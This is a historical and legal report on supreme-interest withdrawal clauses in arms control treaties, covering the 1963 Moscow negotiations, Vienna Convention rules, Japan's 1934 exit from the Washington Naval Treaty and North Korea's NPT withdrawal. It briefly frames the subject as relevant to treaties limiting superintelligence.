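# Supreme-interest withdrawal clauses and exit from arms control treaties

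## What a supreme-interest clause says and where it came from

A supreme-interest clause is a treaty article that lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events, related to the treaty's subject, have jeopardized its supreme interests. Most arms control treaties since 1963 contain one. The departing state announces its decision, waits out a notice period of some months and then stops being a party, and no court or council has to approve. Governments have seldom withdrawn this way. The United States did so in 2002, when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. According to Ahlström's *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, North Korea's 2003 announcement that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the first use of such a clause against a modern multilateral arms control agreement. People drafting treaties to ban superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability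 across nearly all cognitive tasks) also have to decide what exit, if any, to offer.

The most familiar version is Article X.1 of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the 1968 treaty under which nearly all states without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them. It gives each party, "in exercising its national sovereignty", the right to withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty ...". The party must give three months' notice to all other parties and to the United Nations Security Council, and the notice must include "a statement of the extraordinary events it regards as having jeopardized ...".

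### The clause phrase by phrase

The word "decides" matters most legally. A state gains the right to leave when it concludes that its supreme interests are in danger, and Article X provides no procedure for anyone else to confirm that conclusion. Lawyers call such a condition self-judging. The sentence about the notice repeats the idea, since the state lists the events that it "regards" as having endangered those interests.

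A self-judging right still has some legal limits. Under the basic rule of treaties, *pacta sunt servanda*, states must keep their agreements in good faith. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, a note in the Michigan Journal of International Law, quotes the jurist Egon Schwelb, who accepted that each state interprets the clause for itself but denied that the parties could have meant to abandon this rule. He held that the decision "must nevertheless be made in good faith". But the clause names no judge of good faith either. The dispute over whether Article X sets conditions that other parties may test became urgent with North Korea's departure.

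The events must also relate to the treaty's subject matter, so on the face of the text a government cannot leave the NPT over a trade quarrel or a border incident. But the events need not be anyone else's doing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX* reprints President Clinton's August 1995 statement on when he would use the equivalent clause in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which was then still under negotiation. If his officials could no longer certify a critical type of American warhead as safe and reliable, he would be prepared, in consultation with Congress, to invoke "supreme national interests" and test. A fault in the country's own arsenal would have been enough, even if no rival had cheated and no new nuclear power had appeared.

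No treaty defines "supreme interests". The reference to national sovereignty gives the withdrawing state no power beyond what the word "decides" already gives it. Soviet diplomats argued in 1963 that every state may leave a treaty when its highest interests require it, with or without a withdrawal clause, and the reference to sovereignty fits that view.

The duty to notify matters more in practice than the duty to give reasons. The Security Council cannot veto a withdrawal under Article X, but three months' notice gives it time to consider using its powers under the UN Charter to respond to a threat to the peace. Ahlström, writing as deputy director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, judged that the duty to give reasons restrained neither the United States in 2002 nor North Korea in 2003, and that neither government's explanation was persuasive. He also explained that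 a state using the clause does not breach *pacta sunt servanda*, because the right to leave is part of the bargain it promised to keep.

### Moscow, July 1963

The formula comes from Article IV of the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but permits underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crosses a border. Averell Harriman for the United States, Lord Hailsham for Britain and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, settled the text in Moscow in the second half of July. The State Department later published the American delegation's cables, which record the argument over the withdrawal clause almost day by day.

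In August 1962 the Western governments had presented two draft treaties to the ENDC, the eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva, one for a partial test ban and one that would have banned all tests everywhere. By the time of the Moscow talks, the partial ban draft included two articles that the Soviet side disliked. One permitted nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, and the other gave parties a right to withdraw.

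On 16 July, Gromyko asked to remove the withdrawal article. Harriman reported in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* that Gromyko argued any government, including the Soviet one, might have hypothetical situations in mind, but that writing them down would "relish this possibility" and make the public think less of the treaty. Hailsham sympathized, remarking that it was hard to talk about divorce when entering a marriage. As a lawyer, however, he preferred to set out the circumstances for withdrawal beforehand, and he warned that without a rule on notice a party could leave suddenly.

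Khrushchev had told the Western delegations that if France, already a nuclear power, stayed outside the treaty and kept testing, his government would have to examine the situation. Harriman was concerned about China, which had not yet tested a bomb. He told Gromyko that Washington would feel differently about the clause if Moscow could assure it that China would join within a reasonable time or would not become a danger. Gromyko could give no such assurance, and he rejected the comparison with France. Harriman then said he needed wording that named no country but was broad enough to cover the Chinese tests that Washington expected.

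He also needed the approval of the Senate, where a treaty requires the votes of two-thirds of the members present. At each session he repeated that without an exit clause the senators would either refuse the treaty or attach reservations, some of which Moscow might dislike. On 17 July he suggested calling the exit clause a "duration clause" and opening it with the hope that the treaty would last indefinitely, according to the State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*.

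The draft he handed over was far narrower than the final clause. Harriman and Fisher give the text in *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*. A party could reconsider its position only if it determined that another party had broken the treaty, or that some other state had done what the treaty banned. It would have to consult the other parties and give at least 60 days' notice. The notice would count only if given between 60 and 120 days after the event, to prevent a government from withdrawing in the first weeks or using an old explosion as a pretext years later. A party would therefore have remained in the treaty for at least 120 days after the test it complained of. Gromyko said the substance was the same as in the earlier Western position. Hailsham then praised the draft because it limited the right to withdraw.

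By that evening, Gromyko seemed ready to accept a withdrawal clause if the Americans gave up the article on peaceful explosions, Harriman told Washington in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. The next day Gromyko read out a Soviet version that didn't mention violators and based the right to withdraw on "extraordinary circumstances". In the State Department's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18*, Gromyko presents the omission as a kindness, since a clause without violators cast doubt on nobody's intentions.

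Officials in Washington disliked the proposed clause. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18*, George Ball, the under secretary of state, thought senators would find a treaty with such a broad exit illusory. He added that the Soviet Union had justified resuming tests in 1961 in much the same terms as the clause. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, thought the Russians wanted an agreement and would give way if the Americans waited.

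On 19 July the talks nearly broke down over this article. Harriman asked to replace "extraordinary circumstances" with a reference to a nuclear explosion in a prohibited environment, and he hinted that the treaty might depend on it. Hailsham asked Gromyko whether he would object to any attempt to tie the circumstances to a nuclear event, even one that implied no violation, and Gromyko answered "Yes, indeed!" The State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19* also records his summary that broader language would cover explosions anyway, that everyone would understand what it referred to, and that any state could in any case exercise its sovereign right to withdraw.

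The clearest statement of the legal disagreement is in Secretary of State Rusk's instructions in reply, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. Rusk distinguished the power to abrogate a treaty from the right to withdraw under its terms. He wrote that a state always has the power if its supreme national interest is in jeopardy, but has the right only if another party commits a violation, international law recognizes an exception, or the treaty itself provides for withdrawal. He therefore reasoned that a withdrawal clause did not diminish a treaty's dignity, whereas leaving without one, even for reasons everybody accepted, would damage respect for treaties in general. Gromyko's position treated the power and the right as the same thing, which would make a clause superfluous.

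The next morning Gromyko offered a compromise version built on the words "related to the contents of the treaty" (State Department, *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*). Hailsham called it a substantial improvement, and Harriman sent it to Washington. At a meeting there on 21 July, CIA director John McCone accepted a clause of this kind with 60 to 90 days' notice and said he preferred a shorter period to a longer one (State Department, *Memorandum for the Record*, 1963). He gave no reason, but a government worried about a rival's tests would want to be able to leave the treaty quickly.

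According to the State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*, the delegations settled the remaining wording on 22 July by changing only the English translation. They agreed to replace "contents" with "subject matter" and "extraordinary circumstances" with "extraordinary events". Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, printed the article for the House of Commons on 25 July, including its requirement of three months' notice to all other parties.

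The broad wording came from the Soviet Union, which had wanted no exit at all, even though the United States had insisted on one and wanted it to be narrow. The negotiators dropped the list of permitted grounds, the duty to consult and the time limit on old grievances. They kept each party's right to judge for itself whether the grounds for withdrawal existed. They had never argued about this, and the American draft also depended on whether "a party determines" that something had happened. Of Harriman's restrictions, only the link to the treaty's subject matter remained.

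Both events that the negotiators feared then took place. France rejected the treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. Bundy had described a Chinese bomb as "the greatest single threat to the status quo" in the years ahead (Cameron 2020, *What History Can Teach*). Neither Washington nor Moscow withdrew, and no party has withdrawn since. Cameron's history suggests that the Chinese test gave the two superpowers more reason to stay, even though it met the wording of the exit clause, because it made the spread of nuclear weapons a shared worry. They went on to negotiate the NPT together.

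### Notice periods

Later negotiators copied the formula but changed the conditions attached to it. The test ban requires no statement of reasons and no message to the Security Council. The NPT added both requirements, and most later multilateral treaties did the same. The table below refers to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which Washington and Moscow gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and New START, which capped the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. A depositary is the government or official that keeps a treaty's documents.

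| Treaty | Exit article | Notice period | Who receives the notice | Statement of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | IV | 3 months | All other parties | No |
| NPT (1968) | X.1 | 3 months | All other parties, Security Council | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | XIII.2 | 3 months | All other parties, Security Council | Yes |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | XV.2 | 6 months | The other party | Yes |
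| INF Treaty (1987) | XV.2 | 6 months | The other party | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | XVI.2 | 90 days | All other parties, Executive Council, depositary, Security Council | Yes |
| CTBT (1996, not in force) | IX | 6 months | All other parties, Executive Council, depositary, Security Council | Yes |
| New START (2010) | XIV.3 | 3 months | The other party | Yes |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 17 | 12 months, longer in wartime | Depositary | Yes |

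The 2017 nuclear prohibition treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, takes the longest to leave. It requires twelve months' notice, and a state that is at war when that period ends remains bound until it is out of the conflict. The landmine ban has a similar rule. In other treaties, the length of notice follows no obvious logic. The ban on germ weapons, which a laboratory could produce fairly quickly, requires three months' notice, while the ABM Treaty required six, although a national missile defense takes years to build.

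All nine articles deal with the withdrawal of a single state. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed a wider set of treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate, and found that none sets specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. A treaty between two states does end when one of them withdraws.

### The rules when a treaty is silent

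The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, contains the default rules on ending and leaving treaties. It entered into force in 1980 and does not apply retroactively, and the United States never ratified it. Governments and courts nevertheless treat much of it as customary law that binds all states.

Under Article 54, a party may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. Article 56 covers treaties that have no provision on withdrawal. A party to such a treaty may not withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and even then the party must give at least twelve months' notice. This rule reflects Rusk's 1963 distinction between the right and the power to leave, since a state normally has no right to leave a treaty that is silent on withdrawal, whatever power it may have to do so.

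A party can also respond to another party's material breach, which Article 60 of the Vienna Convention defines as a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit, or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured side may then terminate or suspend the treaty, in whole or in part. A state that suspends a treaty stops performing its obligations but formally remains a party. In a treaty with more than two parties, the others may suspend or end it by unanimous agreement, either for the violator alone or for everybody. A single state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. In treaties in which one party's breach "radically changes the position of every party", a phrase that the drafters wrote with disarmament in mind, any innocent party may suspend its own performance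 altogether, but it may not terminate the treaty on that ground alone.

Article 62 allows a state to invoke changed circumstances as a ground for leaving a treaty only if the change is fundamental, the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use this ground to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on dams along the Danube, and said that the plea should be applied only in exceptional cases.

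Fundamental change of circumstances can justify withdrawal only if the parties did not foresee the change, so dangers that negotiators can name in advance need their own article. Harriman and Gromyko spent days discussing what would follow if China or France tested. Under a rule like Article 62, either government would then have found it very hard to call such a test unforeseen. Finke suggests that the conditions of Article 62 might be met if a state outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. If the negotiators had openly planned for that possibility, the members would have the same difficulty calling the change unforeseen.

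The procedure also differs. Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention, a state that relies on breach or changed circumstances must notify the other parties and ordinarily wait three months. If one of them objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. An objection to a withdrawal under a supreme-interest clause does not stop the notice period from running.

Unless the treaty provides or the parties agree otherwise, Article 70 releases a departing state from further performance but preserves the rights, obligations and legal situations that arose while it was a party. A state that violated the treaty before leaving therefore remains responsible for the violation.

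In 1997, North Korea tested the rule on treaties without a withdrawal clause by trying to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It had joined the covenant, one of the two main UN human rights treaties, in 1981. In August 1997, days after a UN human rights body criticized its record, North Korea notified the Secretary-General that it was withdrawing. The UN Secretariat answered in September with a memorandum giving the Secretary-General's opinion that withdrawal did not appear possible unless every other party agreed, which did not happen.

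The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, explained the refusal that autumn in its General Comment No. 26. It argued that the drafters had deliberately left out an exit clause, since a protocol that the General Assembly adopted with the covenant in 1966 expressly lets states denounce the protocol. The committee also argued that rights under the covenant belong to the people living in a state's territory, so a government cannot take them away by withdrawing. North Korea did not persist, and by 2000 it was again submitting reports to the committee.

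The second of those arguments would not transfer easily to arms control, where governments make promises to one another and each one's protection depends on what the others do. A lawyer could plausibly argue that such a treaty by its nature implies some right to leave when that protection fails. Nobody can be sure in advance whether this argument would succeed, which is one more reason for negotiators to write down the terms for leaving.

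### Why governments write exits into treaties

An exit clause works like insurance for a government that signs a permanent treaty, because the government cannot know what its rivals will do in twenty years or whether the agreement will work as intended. If it can leave, joining is less risky, and it may accept stricter obligations than it would take on forever. Laurence Helfer, a scholar of international law, made this case in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) and also described the drawback. The easier it is to leave, the less each party can rely on the others, and the more useful a threat to leave becomes in bargaining.

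The arguments for and against an exit clause were already present in Moscow, where Harriman could not bring the United States into the treaty without one and Gromyko feared that one would make the treaty look weaker. Ball and Rusk shared some of that fear, so they fought over the wording once they had won the principle. Finke adds that a government that changes its mind is more likely to break the rules if the agreement leaves it too little freedom. An open withdrawal with months of warning does less harm to the remaining parties than a secret violation, because they can prepare for it.

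Arms control agreements require little notice of withdrawal compared with treaties in general. Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied 86 international agreements in *Exit, No Exit* (2010), and Finke reports that a four-month notice period would be at the 28th percentile of their sample, so most of the agreements require longer notice. The test ban, the NPT and New START require only three months. McCone's preference in 1963 suggests a reason for such short periods. Although surprise does the most damage in security treaties, each government thinks it may be the one that needs to leave quickly.

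States still leave treaties regularly. Helfer counted about 1,550 denunciations and withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, among about 5,400 multilateral treaties. That is a small share of the commitments governments made, since a single treaty may have dozens of members. His figures cover every subject, from postal conventions to fisheries, and in many cases states were replacing an old agreement with a newer one. The figures do not include a separate rate for supreme-interest clauses, which governments have used too rarely for a rate to mean much. They also exclude threats to withdraw that never led to formal notice, which may be how exit clauses have most of their influence.

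Ahlström worried that the few withdrawals could make other governments more willing to leave because, he wrote, neither the United States nor North Korea had suffered negative consequences.

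## Japan leaves the Washington Naval Treaty, 1934–1936

Supreme-interest clauses usually require three to six months' notice. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years, which Japan gave when it decided to leave. The case therefore shows how a long notice period affects the other parties.

### The bargain of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships at great cost. In February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy that capped each navy's tonnage. The table gives the treaty's limits, as printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in Foreign Relations of the United States. The treaty defined capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) as warships, other than aircraft carriers, of more than 10,000 tons or with guns larger than 8 inches.

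| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

The Washington treaty limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. With a few exceptions, the parties also agreed not to start building any until November 1931. In the 1930 London Naval Treaty, the three largest naval powers extended this pause to the end of 1936 and limited their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan accepted its lower ratio partly because the United States and Britain promised, in Article XIX of the Washington treaty, not to build new bases or fortifications in places such as the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong.

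Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936. A party that wanted it to end on that date had to give written notice two years before. Otherwise, the treaty would continue until two years after a party gave notice. The departing party did not have to give a reason. Its notice ended the treaty for all five parties, and they had to meet in conference within a year. This suited a treaty built on ratios, since Britain would hardly have stayed within 525,000 tons while Japan built without limit.

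Two other articles offered some relief before the treaty's term ended. Both let a state decide for itself whether their conditions were met, four decades before the 1963 formula. Under Article XXI, a party could call a conference to revise the treaty if it thought changed circumstances had materially affected its naval security, but it had to keep complying in the meantime. Under Article XXII, a party at war could suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended if the war "in its opinion" affected its naval defense. The others would then try to agree on temporary changes, and if they failed, each of them could suspend its obligations too.

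### Japan gives notice

Many Japanese officers had never accepted the ratio. *Lying to Ourselves*, an article from the U.S. Marine Corps University, describes a navy divided between a "treaty" faction and a "fleet" faction, the latter unofficially led by Admiral Kato Kanji, a bitter opponent of the naval treaties. The army occupied Manchuria in 1931, and in March 1933 Japan announced that it would leave the League of Nations. By 1934 the fleet faction's demand for parity was government policy.

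British, American and Japanese delegates met in London in October 1934 to prepare for the 1935 conference required by the 1930 treaty. Japan wanted the same maximum tonnage for each of the three navies. Ambassador Hirosi Saito said that Japan would discard half its fleet if the others accepted such a limit, according to *Japan to Act*, a wire report of 31 December in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past.

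The United States refused Japan's demand for an equal fleet. Secretary of State Cordell Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, said that every nation was entitled to equal security, but that equal armaments could not provide it to nations with different defensive needs. The United States had coasts on two oceans, and Britain had an empire to guard. Japan would have been the strongest power in the western Pacific if it had kept an equal fleet there. Japan objected to any ratio at all, so the delegates could not settle the matter by offering it a slightly higher one.

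Before Japan gave notice, American diplomats planning how to close the talks wrote that the coming denunciation had "necessarily changed the scope" of them, in a telegram the U.S. State Department later published. The talks ended shortly before Christmas without agreement. *Washington Treaty* (Waikato Times, 20 December 1934) reported that senior naval officers in Japan had "joyfully" sent the news by wireless to the commanders of every squadron and base.

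Saito delivered the notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the end of 1936. In his accompanying note, published as *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, he explained that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly and that none had agreed. A joint notice would have had the same legal effect but would have spread the blame. Saito also wrote that Japan had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement". The day before, The Spectator, in *The Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934), had dismissed a similar declaration as "disingenuous to the point of hypocrisy", since Japan could have proposed lower limits at the conference the treaty required.

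Nobody disputed Japan's right to leave. Hull acknowledged that any nation may choose not to renew a treaty and pointed out that this one remained binding until the end of 1936, which left two years for negotiation. Because Article XXIII did not restrict the reasons for leaving, other governments had no grounds to call the notice invalid.

The conference opened in London on 9 December 1935, less than three weeks before the treaty's deadline for holding it. Japan again asked for a common upper limit, and its delegation walked out on 15 January 1936 when the others refused. The governments still applied the existing rules almost to the last day. The U.S. State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage* lists correspondence as late as 30 December 1936 about which extra ships the United States, Britain and Japan could keep under the 1930 treaty. Both treaties expired the next day, except for the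 1930 treaty's rules on submarine warfare, which had no time limit.

### What Japan did with the two years

The treaty allowed Japan to design battleships larger than those it could build or acquire. The University of Tokyo holds a top-secret report entitled *Study of the Largest Capital Ship That Can Be Launched from a Slipway with Present Shipbuilding Technology*. The title is dated August 1934, the surviving copy is marked April 1935, and the archive files it with the papers for the Yamato class. *Les cuirassés de la classe "Yamato"*, in the French naval history magazine *Navires et Histoire des Marines du Monde*, also dates the naval general staff's secret decision to August 1934. Captain Keiji Fukuda led the six-man design team. If these dates are right, Japan was planning ships beyond the treaty limits at least four months before Saito's assurance to Hull.

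Japanese designers prepared 24 versions of a new battleship in 1934 and 1935, according to Navypedia, an online reference work on warships. The smallest displaced 49,000 tons, 14,000 over the treaty limit. By October 1935 they had settled on nine 46 cm (18.1-inch) guns, armor to withstand shells of nearly that size, and a speed of 27 knots. The detailed design was ready in March 1937.

The Kure Naval Arsenal laid the keel of the battleship Yamato on 4 November 1937, ten months after the treaty expired. The design had a standard displacement (its weight without fuel and reserve water) of 64,000 tons, 83 percent above the treaty limit. The navy began a sister ship, Musashi, in March 1938 and commissioned Yamato in December 1941.

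Japan started building no new battleships before its promise not to do so expired, but its heavy cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit. Some of Italy's did too, and neither government admitted it at the time.

### What the other powers did

In March 1934, nine months before Japan gave notice, Congress authorized the American navy to build up to its treaty limits, which it had never reached. Until then, Congress had held back American construction more than the treaty had. Japanese shipyards had launched a steady stream of cruisers, destroyers, carriers and submarines between the wars while American yards "slept", as the U.S. Naval Institute (1951) put it.

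Britain made the best use of the notice period. In July 1936 it ordered the battleships King George V and Prince of Wales, and its shipyards laid both keels on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaties expired. The United States laid the keel of North Carolina on 27 October 1937, eight days before Japan began Yamato.

Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty in London on 25 March 1936. Its text appears in *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, on the naval reference site NavWeaps. The signatories gave up the tonnage ratios but still limited the size and guns of individual ships. They agreed to share their building plans every year, and the details of each ship at least four months before laying its keel. The treaty was to last until the end of 1942.

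The negotiators knew that Japan might build without limits, so they included clauses, later called escalator clauses, that let the parties relax some limits without leaving the treaty. Article 4 limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but raised the limit to 16 if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted 14 by 1 April 1937. Article 6 suspended the building of certain cruisers, but a party could build them if "in his opinion" another power's cruiser building materially affected its security. That party had to notify the others and give its reasons, and the others could then build such cruisers too. Under Article 25, parties could exceed the limits on battleships, carriers and submarines to the extent they thought necessary if a power outside the treaty built larger ones.

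Japan did not accept the 14-inch limit on battleship guns in the Second London Naval Treaty, so the limit rose to 16 inches in April 1937. The United States then gave North Carolina 16-inch guns. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its new ships and kept them rather than delay construction. Early in 1938 Britain, the United States and France asked Japan whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, and it declined to answer. They invoked Article 25 in March and agreed in June on a new limit of 45,000 tons, 19,000 tons less than Yamato. Britain then designed the Lion class, of about 40,000 tons with 16-inch guns, but never finished any of the ships.

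### What two years bought

The other powers gained a fixed date to plan around. Britain could order ships in advance and start building them on the first legal day, and three governments had time to negotiate a successor treaty before the old one lapsed. However, the new treaty did not enter into force until July 1937, so there were no general limits on warships for almost seven months.

The notice period probably did little to delay Yamato. The ship's detailed design was not ready until March 1937, more than two months after the treaty expired, so Japan could not have laid the keel much earlier even without the treaty. The designers may have worked to the treaty's timetable, and with only three months' notice they might have hurried. But the dates suggest that the two-year notice period covered little more than the ship's design work.

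The notice period also gave the other parties no information about what Japan was preparing. The Washington treaty required parties to exchange data on permitted replacement ships, but it did not cover designs or provide for inspections. According to NavWeaps, the Japanese called the battleship Yamato's guns "special type 40 cm" from the start to make them sound like 16-inch weapons. American photo interpreters correctly estimated the guns' size only in February 1944, after reconnaissance aircraft had photographed a Yamato-class ship at Truk, a Japanese base in the Pacific.

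The ignorance harmed the United States less than it might have. *Blinded by the Rising Sun*, a University of Calgary thesis on American intelligence between 1920 and 1941, finds that analysts misjudged Japanese technology and tactics but assessed Japanese industry accurately. The thesis argues that the industrial estimates mattered more because the Americans planned for a long war of attrition. By one common estimate, the United States had 32 percent of the world's industrial production and Japan had 3.5 percent. Yamato is known to have fired on enemy ships only once, and American aircraft sank both Yamato and its sister ship, Musashi.

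The other governments also had time to respond because battleships take so long to build. Breakout time is how long a state needs to obtain what a treaty forbids after deciding to do so. Counting from the first studies in August 1934, Yamato's was more than seven years, over three times the notice period. Most of that time came after the treaty expired, when the United States also did much of its rearming. Congress approved a large naval expansion in 1938 and a far larger one, of about 70 percent, in July 1940 after France fell.

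Japan did not reconsider during the two years, and its position at the conference in January 1936 was essentially the same as in London in 1934. By 1936, a government that gave up the demand for parity would have had to overcome opposition from its own navy.

### Was the treaty a success without an exit clause?

Finke's 2026 paper on agreements to limit AI recommends against a withdrawal clause unless a state outside the agreement could realistically catch up, partly because of the "relative success" of the Washington treaty. Finke also writes that a party could give notice only after a minimum term of about 14 years, and that Japan did so "at the end of the 24-year period".

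The treaty text contradicts both statements about notice. The treaty was in force for a little over 13 years, from 17 August 1923 to 31 December 1936, and Japan gave notice in the twelfth year. Article XXIII allowed a party to give notice during the minimum term. The figure of 24 may be a misprint for 14, but the sequence would still be wrong, because Finke describes Japan as staying for the whole term before deciding to leave. Japan's notice ended the treaty on the earliest date that Article XXIII allowed.

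The treaty achieved a good deal while it lasted. The powers scrapped old battleships, abandoned most of those under construction and started very few new ones. Time magazine, reporting Japan's notice, called the treaty the first successful agreement to limit armaments on a world scale. But the powers shifted some of their competition to ships that the treaty did not cap, so they needed a second treaty in 1930. Japan built up to the limits of that treaty and then put more money into naval aircraft, which neither treaty restricted.

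The Washington treaty also allowed parties to leave. A party could withdraw without giving a reason, which is easier to justify than a supreme-interest withdrawal, and in wartime it could suspend most of its obligations on its own judgment. However, the treaty had no quick way out in peacetime. The best argument for Finke's view is that Japan, which announced its departure from the League in 1933, might have left the naval treaty that year too if it had needed only three months' notice. The fixed term may have kept Japan in the treaty for three more years, although a government determined to build more warships could also have broken the treaty.

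The ABM Treaty, which had a six-month supreme-interest clause, lasted almost 30 years, more than twice as long as the Washington treaty. Both lifespans depended heavily on relations between the parties, so neither proves much about the treaty's exit article. The Washington treaty is better evidence for a fixed minimum term and a long notice period than for omitting a withdrawal clause.

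## North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1993–2006

North Korea had done most of the work on a bomb before it left the NPT, whereas Japan was still designing its giant battleships when the Washington treaty lapsed. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993, suspended the announcement one day before it took effect, and declared in January 2003 that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. No other party has left, so arguments about the meaning of Article X usually focus on this case.

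### The missing plutonium, 1985–1994

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a running reactor, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically from the spent fuel. By the mid-1980s North Korea was running a small 5-megawatt reactor that it had built itself at its Yongbyon complex. During the 1980s it also began building two larger reactors and a reprocessing plant, which it called a radiochemical laboratory. It joined the NPT in December 1985 at Moscow's urging. According to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT*, the Soviet Union would apparently supply two more reactors only if North Korea was a member of the treaty.

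Treaty members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. The treaty allows 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement. North Korea took more than six years, until April 1992, and then gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear holdings. Inspectors arrived in May to check it. They found that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported, and they asked to take samples at two waste sites that could settle the question. North Korea refused. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of the two sites, which the safeguards agreement allowed.

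On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave three months' notice that it would leave the NPT. It cited Team Spirit, an American and South Korean military exercise, and the alleged bias of the inspectors. It claimed that their request for access rested on intelligence fabricated by the United States. The IAEA referred the dispute to the Security Council in April. According to Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal*, most members, including four of the five permanent members, seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no nuclear weapons. China, the fifth, would not agree, so the Council only called on North Korea to admit the inspectors. North Korea ignored the call. American diplomats then opened direct talks, and on 11 June North Korea "suspended" its withdrawal, one day before it was due to take effect.

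The crisis was at its worst a year later. By March 1994 the IAEA had pulled its inspectors out, and in May North Korea began to unload the Yongbyon reactor's spent fuel without them. The fuel was the best remaining evidence of how much plutonium the reactor had produced. The United States seriously considered military action, but former President Jimmy Carter met the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung in June, and the two governments returned to negotiation. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, put Carter's visit in 1993 and credit it with stopping the withdrawal. The International Peace Institute's chronology shows that North Korea had suspended its notice a year before he arrived. It did so in return for talks with Washington, before the United States had come close to using force.

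### The freeze and the one-day notice, 1994–2003

In October 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea promised to freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium program under IAEA inspection, and to remain in the NPT. The United States promised shipments of heavy fuel oil, two light-water power reactors and formal assurances that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against North Korea. The freeze held for eight years, and North Korea produced no plutonium in that time. But the IAEA never managed to verify the inventory North Korea had declared in 1992, so nobody outside the country knew how much plutonium it had already separated.

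The arrangement ended in a dispute over uranium enrichment. In October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, told North Korean officials that the United States had evidence of a secret enrichment program. They reportedly admitted it but later denied having done so. By the end of the year the United States and its partners had stopped the fuel oil shipments, and North Korea had removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment and told the inspectors to leave. On 6 January 2003 the IAEA's board called on North Korea to readmit the inspectors.

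North Korea answered on 10 January by announcing that its withdrawal would take effect "automatically and immediately" the next day. It argued that it owed no further notice because it had suspended its first notice in 1993 with only one day of the three months left. In a letter to the other parties, it complained that President George W. Bush had included it in an "axis of evil" and that the American policy of preemptive strikes was aimed at it. It also stated that it had "no intention of making nuclear weapons" (du Preez and Potter, *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, April 2003).

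If North Korea was right that only one day of its notice remained, it left on 11 January 2003. According to du Preez and Potter, most governments treated the announcement as a new notice that would expire on 10 April. Article X does not mention suspension, and the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect but has no rule for pausing one. North Korea's method would defeat the purpose of the notice period, because any party could give notice once, suspend it on the last day, and keep the right to leave overnight indefinitely. The dispute soon lost its practical importance because three months passed and North Korea did not return to the treaty.

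### What North Korea had when it left

| Asset | Condition at the end of 2002 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon | Shut down since 1994 | Restarted early in 2003 |
| Reprocessing plant | Shut down since 1994 | The United States reported activity there within months |
| Spent fuel unloaded in 1994 | In storage, unprocessed | The United States suspected that North Korea had begun to reprocess it in 2003 |
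| Plutonium separated before the 1992 inspections | Never accounted for; by common estimate enough for one or two weapons | Unknown |
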